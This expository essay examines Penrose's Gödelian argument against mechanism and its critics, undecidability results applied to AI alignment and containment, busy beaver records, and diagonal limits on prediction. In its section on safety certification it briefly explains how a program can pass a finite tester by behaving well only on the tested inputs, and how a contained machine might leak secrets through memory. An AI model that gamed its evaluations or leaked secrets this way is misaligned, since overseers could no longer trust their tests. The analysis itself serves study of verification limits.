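Penrose gives a second argument near the end of the same chapter, partly in an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician. This argument avoids these objections. Chalmers thought most commentators had missed it, and Penrose (1996), replying to nine of them, complained that only Chalmers had discussed it in detail.

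Let "I am F" mean that the formal system F proves exactly what I could prove by any humanly possible method. In the mathematician's voice, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Whatever I can prove is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, and adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′, written G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
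5. I have now proved the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. If I am F, then F proves whatever I can prove, including this conditional.
7. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4.
8. So I am not F, and the same reasoning works for any other formal system.

The mathematician infers that F is sound from the supposition that F captures their own reasoning, together with their trust in that reasoning, so they never have to inspect F. In Chalmers's summary, the mathematician also has to know "I am F", so the argument shows only that we could never discover which system we are. Penrose corrects this by pointing out that the mathematician only has to suppose "I am F", so the argument, if it works, shows that we are not any system that someone could present to us.

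### The contradiction without the machine

Chalmers found no obvious flaw at first, though he felt the conclusion came "as if by magic". After discussions with Daryl McCullough, another commentator, he traced the problem to step 2. He showed that a reasoner who is certain of its own consistency falls into contradiction even without the assumption that it is a machine.

Take a reasoner that can do Peano arithmetic and can also talk about its own beliefs. Chalmers assumes four things:

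- If it can assert a sentence, it can also assert that it believes that sentence.
- It asserts that whenever it believes A and also believes "if A, then B", it believes B.
- It asserts that whenever it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It asserts that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's coding provides a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it believes G. It would also believe that it does not believe G, because this follows from G, so it would believe a contradiction. The reasoner can work all this out, and it asserts that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner has asserted G. By the first assumption, it can also assert that it believes G, which contradicts its conclusion.

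This argument is close to the proof of Gödel's second theorem, except that no step requires a program that can list the reasoner's beliefs. The contradiction resembles the one Benacerraf derived from "I cannot prove this sentence". He assumed that everything a person can prove is true, while Chalmers needs only the weaker assumption that the reasoner is certain of its consistency. Penrose blamed the contradiction in step 7 on the supposition "I am F", but the reasoner reaches a contradiction even without that supposition.

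Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know this "unassailably". Mathematicians' ordinary confidence in their methods is not enough for the argument. If the mathematician is only very sure of being sound, step 5 produces a well-supported belief instead of a proof. F contains only what the mathematician can prove, so it need not contain the conditional, and step 6 fails.

### Penrose's restriction

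Penrose found it unlikely that mathematicians cannot trust their own proofs, since the purpose of a proof is to "instil belief". He thought Chalmers and McCullough got their contradiction by letting the reasoner assert sentences of every kind, much as careless talk about the set of all sets leads to paradox. He proposed considering only sentences which state that a certain program never finishes on a certain input. Ordinary Gödel sentences and Goldbach's conjecture are both of this type.

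He imagines a reasoner that asserts a sentence of this type exactly when it is true. The reasoner may privately reflect that it is never wrong. Chalmers's sentence G is about beliefs and is not of this type, so the reasoner never asserts it, and no contradiction arises. Such a reasoner is logically possible, although no program could implement it.

Restricting the argument's assumptions to arithmetic preserves self-trust but makes other steps fail. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that steps 3 and 5 no longer follow. The conditional in step 5 contains "I am F", which is a statement about what a mind can prove, so the conditional is not arithmetical. The restricted assumptions therefore don't allow the mathematician to conclude that F must prove it. In step 3, F′ proves a sentence S whenever F proves "if I am F, then S", so trusting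 F′ about arithmetic requires trusting F about such conditionals, which the restricted assumptions don't cover.

In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman gives an example of how step 3 fails. He noticed that Penrose used "sound" in two senses, sometimes to mean being right about all of arithmetic and sometimes to mean being right only about sentences stating that a program never finishes. For systems that include Peano arithmetic, soundness in the second sense is the same as consistency.

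Feferman adds to Peano arithmetic the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the new system is consistent and therefore sound in the second sense. The new system's own Gödel sentence is true, but it implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. Adding a truth to a system that is sound only in Penrose's restricted sense can therefore make the system inconsistent. Step 3 depends on this never happening.

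Feferman gave the example to correct a passage in which Penrose wrote that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. He listed several such errors, including a confusion between consistency and the stronger property of omega-consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections and changed the later printings. Feferman did not think the errors by themselves undermined Penrose's conclusion. He too found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer, but his reason was that mathematicians find proofs through insight and experience, not by searching mechanically through every possible proof. Gödel's theorem did not strengthen that conviction, because it limits which theorems a machine can produce, however it finds them.

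### A theory of truth for the argument

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) tests Penrose's argument in a theory that handles the self-application paradoxes that had hindered Gödel.

Logicians usually avoid paradoxes about truth by using a typed notion of truth, which applies only to sentences that do not themselves mention truth. According to *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Lucas's argument needs only typed truth, and results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that it cannot be proved in that setting that the mind surpasses every machine. Penrose's argument needs type-free notions of truth and provability, which also apply to sentences about truth and provability. It needs them because in step 3 the mathematician calls F′ sound, and F′ has an axiom about what the mathematician can prove, while in step 5 the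 mathematician proves something about his own powers of proof.

Stern cites theorems by John Myhill and Richard Montague showing that two obvious rules for type-free provability are inconsistent in any theory that includes some basic arithmetic. Penrose's argument uses both rules. The first is that whatever I can prove is so, and the second is that whenever the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that I can prove it.

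Koellner's theory, DTK, restricts them. It extends a theory of truth by Feferman and is named after three predicates: D for determinate sentences, T for true ones, and K for those that an idealized human mind can know. Corradini and Galvan explain in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024) that a determinate sentence is one capable of being true or false. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but paradoxical sentences are not. DTK allows the step from a sentence to "this sentence is true" only if the sentence is determinate. Likewise, after proving a theorem, we must also prove that it is determinate before we may add that the mind can know it.

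Koellner proves that DTK establishes Gödel's disjunction, that either no machine matches the mind or some mathematical truths are beyond human proof. But he proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute either half. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK because it goes from "I am F" to "it is true that I am F", and from the conditional in step 5 to "I can know this conditional". Koellner holds that neither "I am F" nor the conditional is determinate, so DTK's rules for these steps do not apply. The results still hold when he strengthens the principles about what the mind can know, and he gives reasons to expect that they would hold under any plausible change to the theory of truth.

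According to Corradini and Galvan, whether DTK proves the first half depends on its exact wording. DTK proves that no formal system matches the mind on sentences of every kind, but that statement is not determinate, so DTK does not justify calling it true. The version restricted to arithmetic, which Gödel cared about, is determinate, but DTK cannot prove it.

A theorem about DTK does not rule out a better argument from other principles. But Penrose's argument fails in DTK even though DTK idealizes the mind more than a mechanist has to grant. Stern constructs another theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature Stern considers pathological.

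Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, defend part of the argument. They read "I am F" as "F and I agree about all of arithmetic", which is determinate, so both disputed steps become legitimate. The result is weaker than Penrose wanted. If F matches the mind in arithmetic, the mind knows at least one truth outside arithmetic that F does not prove. In Penrose's argument, that truth would be a conditional about the mind's own powers, so F could still prove every theorem about numbers that any mathematician could.

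In their 2024 paper, Corradini and Galvan add that a machine might also prove arithmetical sentences that people cannot, and that people could then never know that the machine is consistent. Their proof assumes that a consistent system is sound. Feferman's system is a counterexample, because it is consistent but proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which people cannot prove because it is false. The claim becomes correct if "sound" replaces "consistent". If people knew that a machine was sound about arithmetic, they could accept every arithmetical sentence it proved, so it could not prove any that they could not. They could also accept its Gödel sentence, which it could not prove.

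### Trusting another system

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, base a theorem about AI on this last possibility. They later revised the paper under the title *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. The theorem states that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- A system is accurate if it answers every question either correctly or with "don't know". The first version called this "safe".
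- A system is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, whether because of a proof or because of its record.
- A system is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it. The first version called this "artificial general intelligence".

One of their tasks is to determine whether a given program finishes on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A is deterministic and always gives an answer. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A outputs "always finishes", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate A cannot output "always finishes", because that would make the answer wrong. So the program stops, and people who trust A to be accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A itself must answer "don't know".

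A more elaborate program handles systems that use chance. It takes as input a program P and a complete record of one possible run of A on P. It checks the record step by step and stops if the record is invalid or does not end with "always finishes". Otherwise, it runs P on the same input and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. If A is accurate, P finishes, so the new program always finishes.

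If A had even one possible run that correctly approved this program, then the program, given itself and the record of that run as input, would have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible. Therefore, an accurate A approves the program with probability zero. A coin toss helped the agent in the bit game because the environment had no access to the result, but it does not help A because the program has to finish on every input, including the record of any run that approves it.

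Penrose's argument needs a mathematician who is certain of his own soundness, and Chalmers showed that this certainty leads to contradiction. Panigrahy and Sharan instead have one party trust another, which leads to no such contradiction, just as set theory can consistently prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But as a result, their theorem does not separate people from machines. A second program with "A is accurate" among its axioms can also prove that the program built against A always finishes. And if some program reproduces a person's answers, a program built against that person creates the same difficulty. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

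The definitions are also very strict. A system that makes one mistake in a billion questions is not accurate, and one that misses a single problem a person can solve is not human-level. Few mathematicians, if any, could solve every problem that some other mathematician can. A gets no credit for partial answers under these definitions. It could reply "don't know" and attach a proof that, if A is accurate, the program always finishes. A reader who trusted A could then conclude that the program always finishes, but A would still count as having failed.

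In one result, Panigrahy and Sharan weaken the accuracy requirement to a form of calibration. If A outputs "halts" with probability p, the program's real probability of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". They show that for any such A that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99 although A never gives an answer about it. This condition must hold for each program separately, whereas calibration usually means being right on average, as when it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance. The theorem does not cover systems that are calibrated only in this usual sense, which can be badly wrong about particular programs.

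Their result about time limits is closer to practice, because it concerns questions that any computer could answer by running a program for long enough. For any number of steps T, one can write a program that asks A whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A answers no, the program stops immediately, and otherwise it loops forever. If A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps, since it could do so only by making A's answer false. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, however large T is. But A can give the correct answer, no, only after almost T steps, because an earlier no would make the program stop in time. A therefore takes about as long to answer as it would take to run the program for T steps.

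Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They speculate that programs that call the system may become plausible as AI grows more general. Software that uses an AI model to check code is easy to imagine, but it would cause this failure only if it queried the model about itself and then did the opposite of what the model predicted. In the simplest case, both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, so a system whose fixed goal is to avoid false answers does best to reply "don't know".

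## Undecidable problems and the problems agents face

A problem is undecidable if no program answers all of its questions correctly. The halting problem is the standard example, and Panigrahy and Sharan's question of whether a program finishes on every input is another. An undecidable problem contains infinitely many questions, and an agent only ever faces some of them, so undecidability alone doesn't show that an agent in a complicated world will eventually fail.

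### Single questions and infinite families

Any single yes-or-no question is decidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly. We may not know which program is right, but decidability only requires that a correct one exists. Any finite list of such questions is also decidable, because some program contains a table with all the right answers.

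Many famous conjectures can be stated as the question of whether one particular program halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a Turing machine with only 25 states (a state is roughly a line of its program) that goes through the even numbers and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It therefore halts exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is false. Finding out whether it halts may be very hard, because the answer would settle the conjecture, but the halting theorem adds nothing to the difficulty.

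The paper's main result covers the roughly 17 trillion machines with five states and two symbols. When these machines start on a blank tape, the longest run that ever ends takes 47,176,870 steps. A simple program can therefore decide whether any of them halts by running it for that many steps, because a machine that is still going after that will never stop. Every size of machine has such a limit, but the halting problem is undecidable because no program can compute the limit for every size.

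### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that many questions about programs are undecidable, as the halting problem is. Call a property of programs behavioural if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For example, "never outputs the word LAUNCH" is behavioural, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

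Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs LAUNCH. For any program p and input x, we can write a program W that runs p on x, suppresses p's output, and outputs LAUNCH if p halts. W outputs LAUNCH exactly when p halts on x, so applying the checker to W would solve the halting problem.

The general proof has the same form. Suppose a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Let q be some program that has the property. W now runs p on x and, if p finishes, runs q on W's own input. If p finishes on x, W behaves like q and has the property. If p never finishes, W loops forever and lacks the property.

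Brcic and Yampolskiy call the theorem an ideal tool for proving limits on AI, "within its assumptions". Several people have used it that way. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that no program can determine for every AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws the same conclusion about whether a system has general intelligence. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) does so about whether a system is safe.

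Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a checker that may answer "don't know", but such a checker still can't approve every safe program, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states in its title. If a rulebook never approved a program that outputs LAUNCH and eventually approved every program that doesn't, we could use it to solve the halting problem. We would run p on x while applying the rulebook to W, which outputs LAUNCH exactly when p finishes on x. Either we would see p finish, or p would never finish, in which case W is safe and the rulebook would eventually approve it. Since the halting problem can't be solved, a rulebook that never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones.

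Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is contained, meaning that it never outputs anything harmful. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on how a program works, and that the properties people care about often do. He suggests, for example, that we would hardly call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each message, however good the answers were. Fox accepts that the 2021 definition of containment is behavioural. But he thinks a contained machine must also not leak secrets while it works, for instance by writing one into its memory and then erasing it, and he considers it an open question whether a program could decide containment in that sense.

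Fox is right about the scope of the theorem, but a small change to W brings the undecidability back. Let V be a program that, given an input of n symbols, runs p on x for n steps, then outputs LAUNCH if p has finished and OK if it hasn't. V always answers quickly, and it outputs LAUNCH on some input if and only if p eventually finishes on x. So no program can determine, for every program, whether that program is both fast and harmless, even though speed is not a behavioural property. Majumdar needs an argument of this kind too, because his definition of general intelligence includes limits on computing time and memory.

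V causes trouble only because its inputs can have any length. If no input is longer than 1,000 bits, a checker can try them all, though there are more than 10³⁰¹. Gumbau Mezquita likewise accepts that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no program can do this for every finite system. But a developer releases one system at a time, so in practice the obstacle is how long the search takes.

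### Judging every agent and building one

Rice's theorem limits anyone who has to judge every program, but it does not limit what a particular program can do. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) overlooks this difference when it infers from the halting problem that artificial agents cannot predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. Many programs are easy to predict. For example, an agent with a timer that shuts it down after a million steps can know in advance that it will stop.

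An engineer can also choose which program to write. They can take any program and add a last step that replaces LAUNCH with OK. The new program never outputs LAUNCH, and a checker can confirm this by looking for the last step. If the original program was safe, the new one behaves identically. A rulebook that approves only programs with this step rejects infinitely many safe programs, but it approves at least one program for every safe behaviour.

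Melo and colleagues recommend this general approach. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to judge a finished model. In practice, harm can't be reduced to a single word, so a filter that recognizes it may be extremely hard to write. But that difficulty comes from defining and detecting harm, not from diagonalization.

Gumbau Mezquita doubts that such guarantees survive when a system rewrites itself. He models self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no program can determine for every starting program whether its successor has the same safety status. He concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

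This conclusion is too strong, because the proof relies on programs that were unsafe from the start. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, "safe" means finishing on every input, and the rule turns each program into one that finishes on no input except possibly 0. If we already know that a program is safe, we also know that its successor won't be, so the supposedly undecidable question always has the same answer. A more useful example is a system that rewrites everything except its final filter. It can keep changing forever and will never output LAUNCH.

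He also shows that any tester who checks a finite set of inputs will approve some unsafe program, such as one that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. To build this program, an adversary must know which inputs the tester will use. If the tester picks them at random and keeps them secret, a program that misbehaves on most inputs will almost certainly fail the test, though one that misbehaves very rarely may still pass.

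For some properties, certification does limit the behaviours an engineer can build. Suppose a rulebook approves only programs that finish on every input. If we list the approved programs that answer 0 or 1 and flip the diagonal, as in the table of answers, the flipped row belongs to a program that always finishes but behaves unlike any program on the list. This limit applies to the proposal by Melo and colleagues that every AI model come with a guarantee that it stops. It may not matter much, because a rulebook could require a clock that shuts the program down after, say, 2ⁿ steps on an input of n symbols, which would exclude only behaviours that take longer than that to compute.

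### A diagonal argument with a clock

Diagonal arguments also show limits on what computers can do in a fixed amount of time. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem. Roughly, computers with sufficiently more time can solve problems that computers with less time cannot. The proof runs a program for a limited time and then reverses its answer.

A program D takes as input the text of some program p, followed by any amount of padding. The whole input has length n. D runs p on this same input and stops the run after D has taken n³ steps. If p has answered yes or no by then, D gives the opposite answer; otherwise, D answers no. D always finishes in about n³ steps.

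Now suppose some program q always gives the same answers as D but never needs more than n² steps. If D is given the text of q with enough padding, it can finish simulating q within its time limit, because n³ exceeds n² by more than enough to cover the extra steps that simulation takes. D then gives the opposite of q's answer, which contradicts the assumption that the two always agree. So no program can answer all of D's questions within n² steps, although D answers them in about n³.

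With a clock of 2ⁿ steps, the same proof produces a problem that no program can solve in n², n¹⁰⁰, or any other fixed power of n steps. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if a program can solve it within such a number of steps, so D's problem is decidable but intractable. Panigrahy and Sharan use the same trick when they ask whether a program stops within T steps.

The theorem matters in practice because D's questions can be translated into questions people care about. D's questions themselves consist of running programs and contradicting them, and nobody needs the answers.

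### Chess on larger boards

Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein found a natural example in 1981. They extended chess to boards of n by n squares, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. They gave a fast method for turning any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in exponential time into a chess position where White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A fast program for judging chess positions would therefore answer D's questions fast, which is impossible. So any program that judges every position correctly needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

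Gumbau Mezquita classes n-by-n chess as a problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE-complete). This is correct if a rule ends every game after a moderate number of moves. Proving that this version takes a long time requires assuming that some problems solvable in moderate memory can't be solved in moderate time, and Gumbau Mezquita's theorem states this assumption. The result for games of unlimited length doesn't need the assumption because its proof uses a diagonal argument.

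Neither result applies to the ordinary 8-by-8 board. The theorem is about how the work grows as n increases, and the ordinary board has a fixed number of positions, about 10⁴⁴ by Gumbau Mezquita's estimate. Some program therefore plays perfectly by looking up the best move for each position in a table. We can't build that table by brute force, because a computer that examined 10¹⁸ positions a second would need about three billion billion years. But a cleverer method might not have to examine them all, and the theorem doesn't rule one out.

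Playing chess well is also much easier than playing it perfectly. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that anybody can now use their own computer to train a neural network that beats a grandmaster. An agent whose fixed goal is to win against people can do that without solving chess on any size of board.

### Theorems beyond the standard axioms

Incompleteness could still matter to an agent that needs proofs. Gödel constructed his sentence to be unprovable, but logicians have since found statements of ordinary mathematics that cannot be proved from standard axioms.

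Reuben Goodstein published one in 1944. His sequences start with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2, so that 4 is 2². The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1, which turns 4 into 3³ − 1, or 26. The second step writes 26 in base 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1 to get 41. The sequence continues with 60 and 83 and keeps growing for a very long time. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0, which takes five steps starting from 3 and more than 10 to the power of 121 million steps starting from 4.

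His proof replaces each base with the ordinal ω. The resulting ordinals get smaller at every step, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot prove the theorem, which covers all starting numbers. It can prove that the sequence reaches 0 for any particular starting number, because that is a finite calculation.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found another example in 1977. Frank Ramsey had proved that if we colour every pair of numbers from 1 to N red or blue, we can find a set of any chosen size whose pairs all have the same colour, provided N is large enough. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the set must have at least as many members as its smallest number, as {3, 8, 20} does. This stronger theorem is still true if we colour groups of any fixed size instead of pairs, and use any number of colours, but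 Peano arithmetic cannot prove this general version.

Set theory proves both theorems. To find a gap in set theory itself, one can write a program that lists everything provable from its standard axioms (ZF) and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it never halts. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) describes a more direct diagonal example, a machine that searches for a proof that it will never stop and stops if it finds one.

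Such a machine can be small. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), by Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson, presents one with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by enthusiasts who study small Turing machines, lists the records since then. The record fell to 748 states later in 2016, to 432 in August 2025, and to 215 after four more improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026. AI systems helped with several of these four improvements.

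The smallest such machine has at least six states, because the proofs that settled all the five-state machines can be carried out in ZF. Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough, according to *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021). BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), lists 964 unsettled six-state machines on 8 September and 797 on 30 September, and attributes much of the progress to AI solvers. By 30 October, BusyBeaverWiki listed 608.

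### What AI proved in 2026

If incompleteness often stood in the way of ordinary mathematics, strong provers would keep running into it. AI systems became strong provers in 2026. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1884, followed in July. Goldberg (2026) notes in *Mathematics and AI* that it takes only a few lines and anyone can check it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October it released another 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

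On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which determines how closely the count of primes follows its expected value. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. Two months earlier, BusyBeaverWiki had noted a 120-state Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so we now know that this machine never halts.

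A long-believed conjecture can turn out to be false, as the Jacobian conjecture did, and some supposed limits on computers are only conjectures. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method takes about n log n, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast. But nobody has proved that n log n is the minimum, and people believe it because decades of effort have produced nothing better. The halting theorem and the time hierarchy theorem can't turn out to be false, because their proofs cover every possible program, including any an AI might invent.

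The successes of 2026 are a biased sample for judging how often incompleteness blocks a prover. Every problem that someone has solved is one that the axioms could settle, and an unsolved problem looks the same whether it is unprovable or just hard. A list drawn up before anyone knew the answers is better evidence. David Hilbert published 23 problems in 1900, and diagonal arguments affected at least three:

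- The first asks whether any infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. ZF and the usual extra axiom of choice cannot settle it.
- The second asks for a proof that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic itself cannot supply.
- The tenth asks for a method to tell whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, and there is no such method.

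All three are about logic, infinite sets or general methods, where one would expect such trouble. The list of five-state Turing machines is even less selective, since it contains every machine of that size. Incompleteness blocked none of the 17 trillion cases. Together with the 2026 results, this suggests that when a prover fails on an ordinary question about numbers, shapes or equations, it will usually be because the proof is too hard to find, and rarely because its axioms are too weak.

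Lucas and Penrose claim only that every sound machine misses some truth that people can see, so these successes don't refute them. Everything that Lean accepts follows from one fixed set of axioms, which has its own Gödel sentence. A program that listed all Lean proofs, shortest first, would eventually have printed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Lucas never had to deny that a machine could prove it. If AI had failed to prove it, that wouldn't have helped his case either, since mathematicians had failed too.

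De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, which these 17 million lines do not. Even if they are right, an agent that only aims to find out which statements are true has achieved its goal. The proof is more relevant to Feferman's view that mathematicians, unlike computers, don't search blindly through every possible proof. No such search could have reached a proof of this length before the stars burned out. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the credit is shared, but Claude is a computer program, and it didn't search blindly either.

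## Sequences built to defeat a given predictor

An agent that chooses actions for their results has to predict those results, so a limit on prediction is also a limit on agents. Researchers usually study prediction as a single task, in which a predictor receives the first few bits of a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. It then receives the actual bit and predicts the one after that. We can code data such as weather readings or share prices as bits, so this task covers many kinds of prediction.

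### Putnam's universal learning machine

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to define exactly how strongly any given evidence supports any given prediction. In 1963, Putnam argued that a correct definition of this kind would let us build the "cleverest possible" learning machine, and he used a diagonal argument to prove that no such machine can exist. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the proof as a conflict between two requirements:

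- The predictor is computable.
- The predictor is reliable on every computable sequence, which means that the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1.

For any computable predictor, we can generate a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and writing down a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to 1. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so it is unreliable on this sequence.

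For example, take a predictor that goes by majority vote among the last three bits, counting missing bits as 0:

| Round | Last three bits | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |

Round 6 has the same last three bits as round 2, so the sequence repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 forever. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives a simpler case, a predictor that assigns equal probability to all sequences of the same length and so always gives each bit a probability of 1/2. If we write 0 whenever there is a tie, the sequence that defeats it is all 0s.

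Carnap replied that he only wanted to learn laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam had said that an adequate method should be able to learn, for example, that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. His restriction does avoid the proof, because a program can list all the exact laws of his type and a computable predictor can learn every one of them, so the sequence that defeats this predictor follows no law of that type. But the restriction is an assumption about the world, and Putnam thought that scientists could discover the prime-number pattern if it were there.

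Putnam also believed that scientists use a method his proof doesn't cover. They propose hypotheses over time and accept the earliest-proposed one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. Putnam found it incredible that a machine could make the best predictions without anyone inventing theories, because then "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

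Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that the comparison is unfair. If a program proposes the hypotheses, the whole method is a program, and some computable sequence defeats it. If the hypotheses come from a source no program can imitate, Carnap's kind of predictor could use that source too.

### How complex a good predictor has to be

A predictor that cannot learn every computable sequence might still learn all the simple ones. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) works out how complex such a predictor must be. Its predictors output a single bit and have unlimited time. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

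Even a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A predictor that always outputs 0 learns every sequence that is eventually all zeros, however long and irregular its beginning. But every predictor p has a defeating sequence, on which it is wrong every time. Like the environment in the bit game, this sequence has complexity at most K(p) + c, where c is a small constant.

Suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. The sequence's complexity is also at most K(p) + c, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

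Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that produce bits forever, and store h in the predictor. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced k + 1 bits. This wait always ends because h of the programs never stop producing bits. The predictor then finds a program whose first k bits match the data and copies its next bit. Programs that eventually stop may cause wrong predictions at first, but there are only finitely many of them. Since there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to n bits, storing h takes about n bits, plus a small number that grows with log₂ n.

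Legg concludes that powerful predictors are "necessarily highly complex", but the bound is low by ordinary standards. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits needs little more than 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is about the length of a sentence. The hard part is finding the right bits, because no program can compute h for every n. If one could, a predictor could use it to compute h and would only have to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, far fewer than the theorem requires.

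Legg then proves that for any sound formal system F, once n is large enough, F cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If F could prove this, a short program could search F's proofs until it found the first such proof, and then print the predictor. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe F and about log₂ n bits for n, so the predictor's complexity is not much greater than log₂ n. But a predictor that learns all these sequences must have a complexity of about n, which is a contradiction when n is large. F therefore has no such proof, even though infinitely many predictors do learn all these sequences. Legg estimates that this happens from an n of around 1,000.

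He infers that we cannot use mathematics to discover extremely powerful predictors, or extremely powerful reinforcement learners, since such learners have to predict their rewards. But the result applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences that take an enormous amount of time to compute.

### The generator has to run the predictor

Legg proves a much more encouraging result for sequences that can be generated within a time limit. A single short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that match the data and have produced the next bit, then predicts the bit given by the first of these in a fixed order. Once n is large enough, the program that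 generates the sequence always passes this test. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order, and each is ruled out once it gives a wrong bit, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

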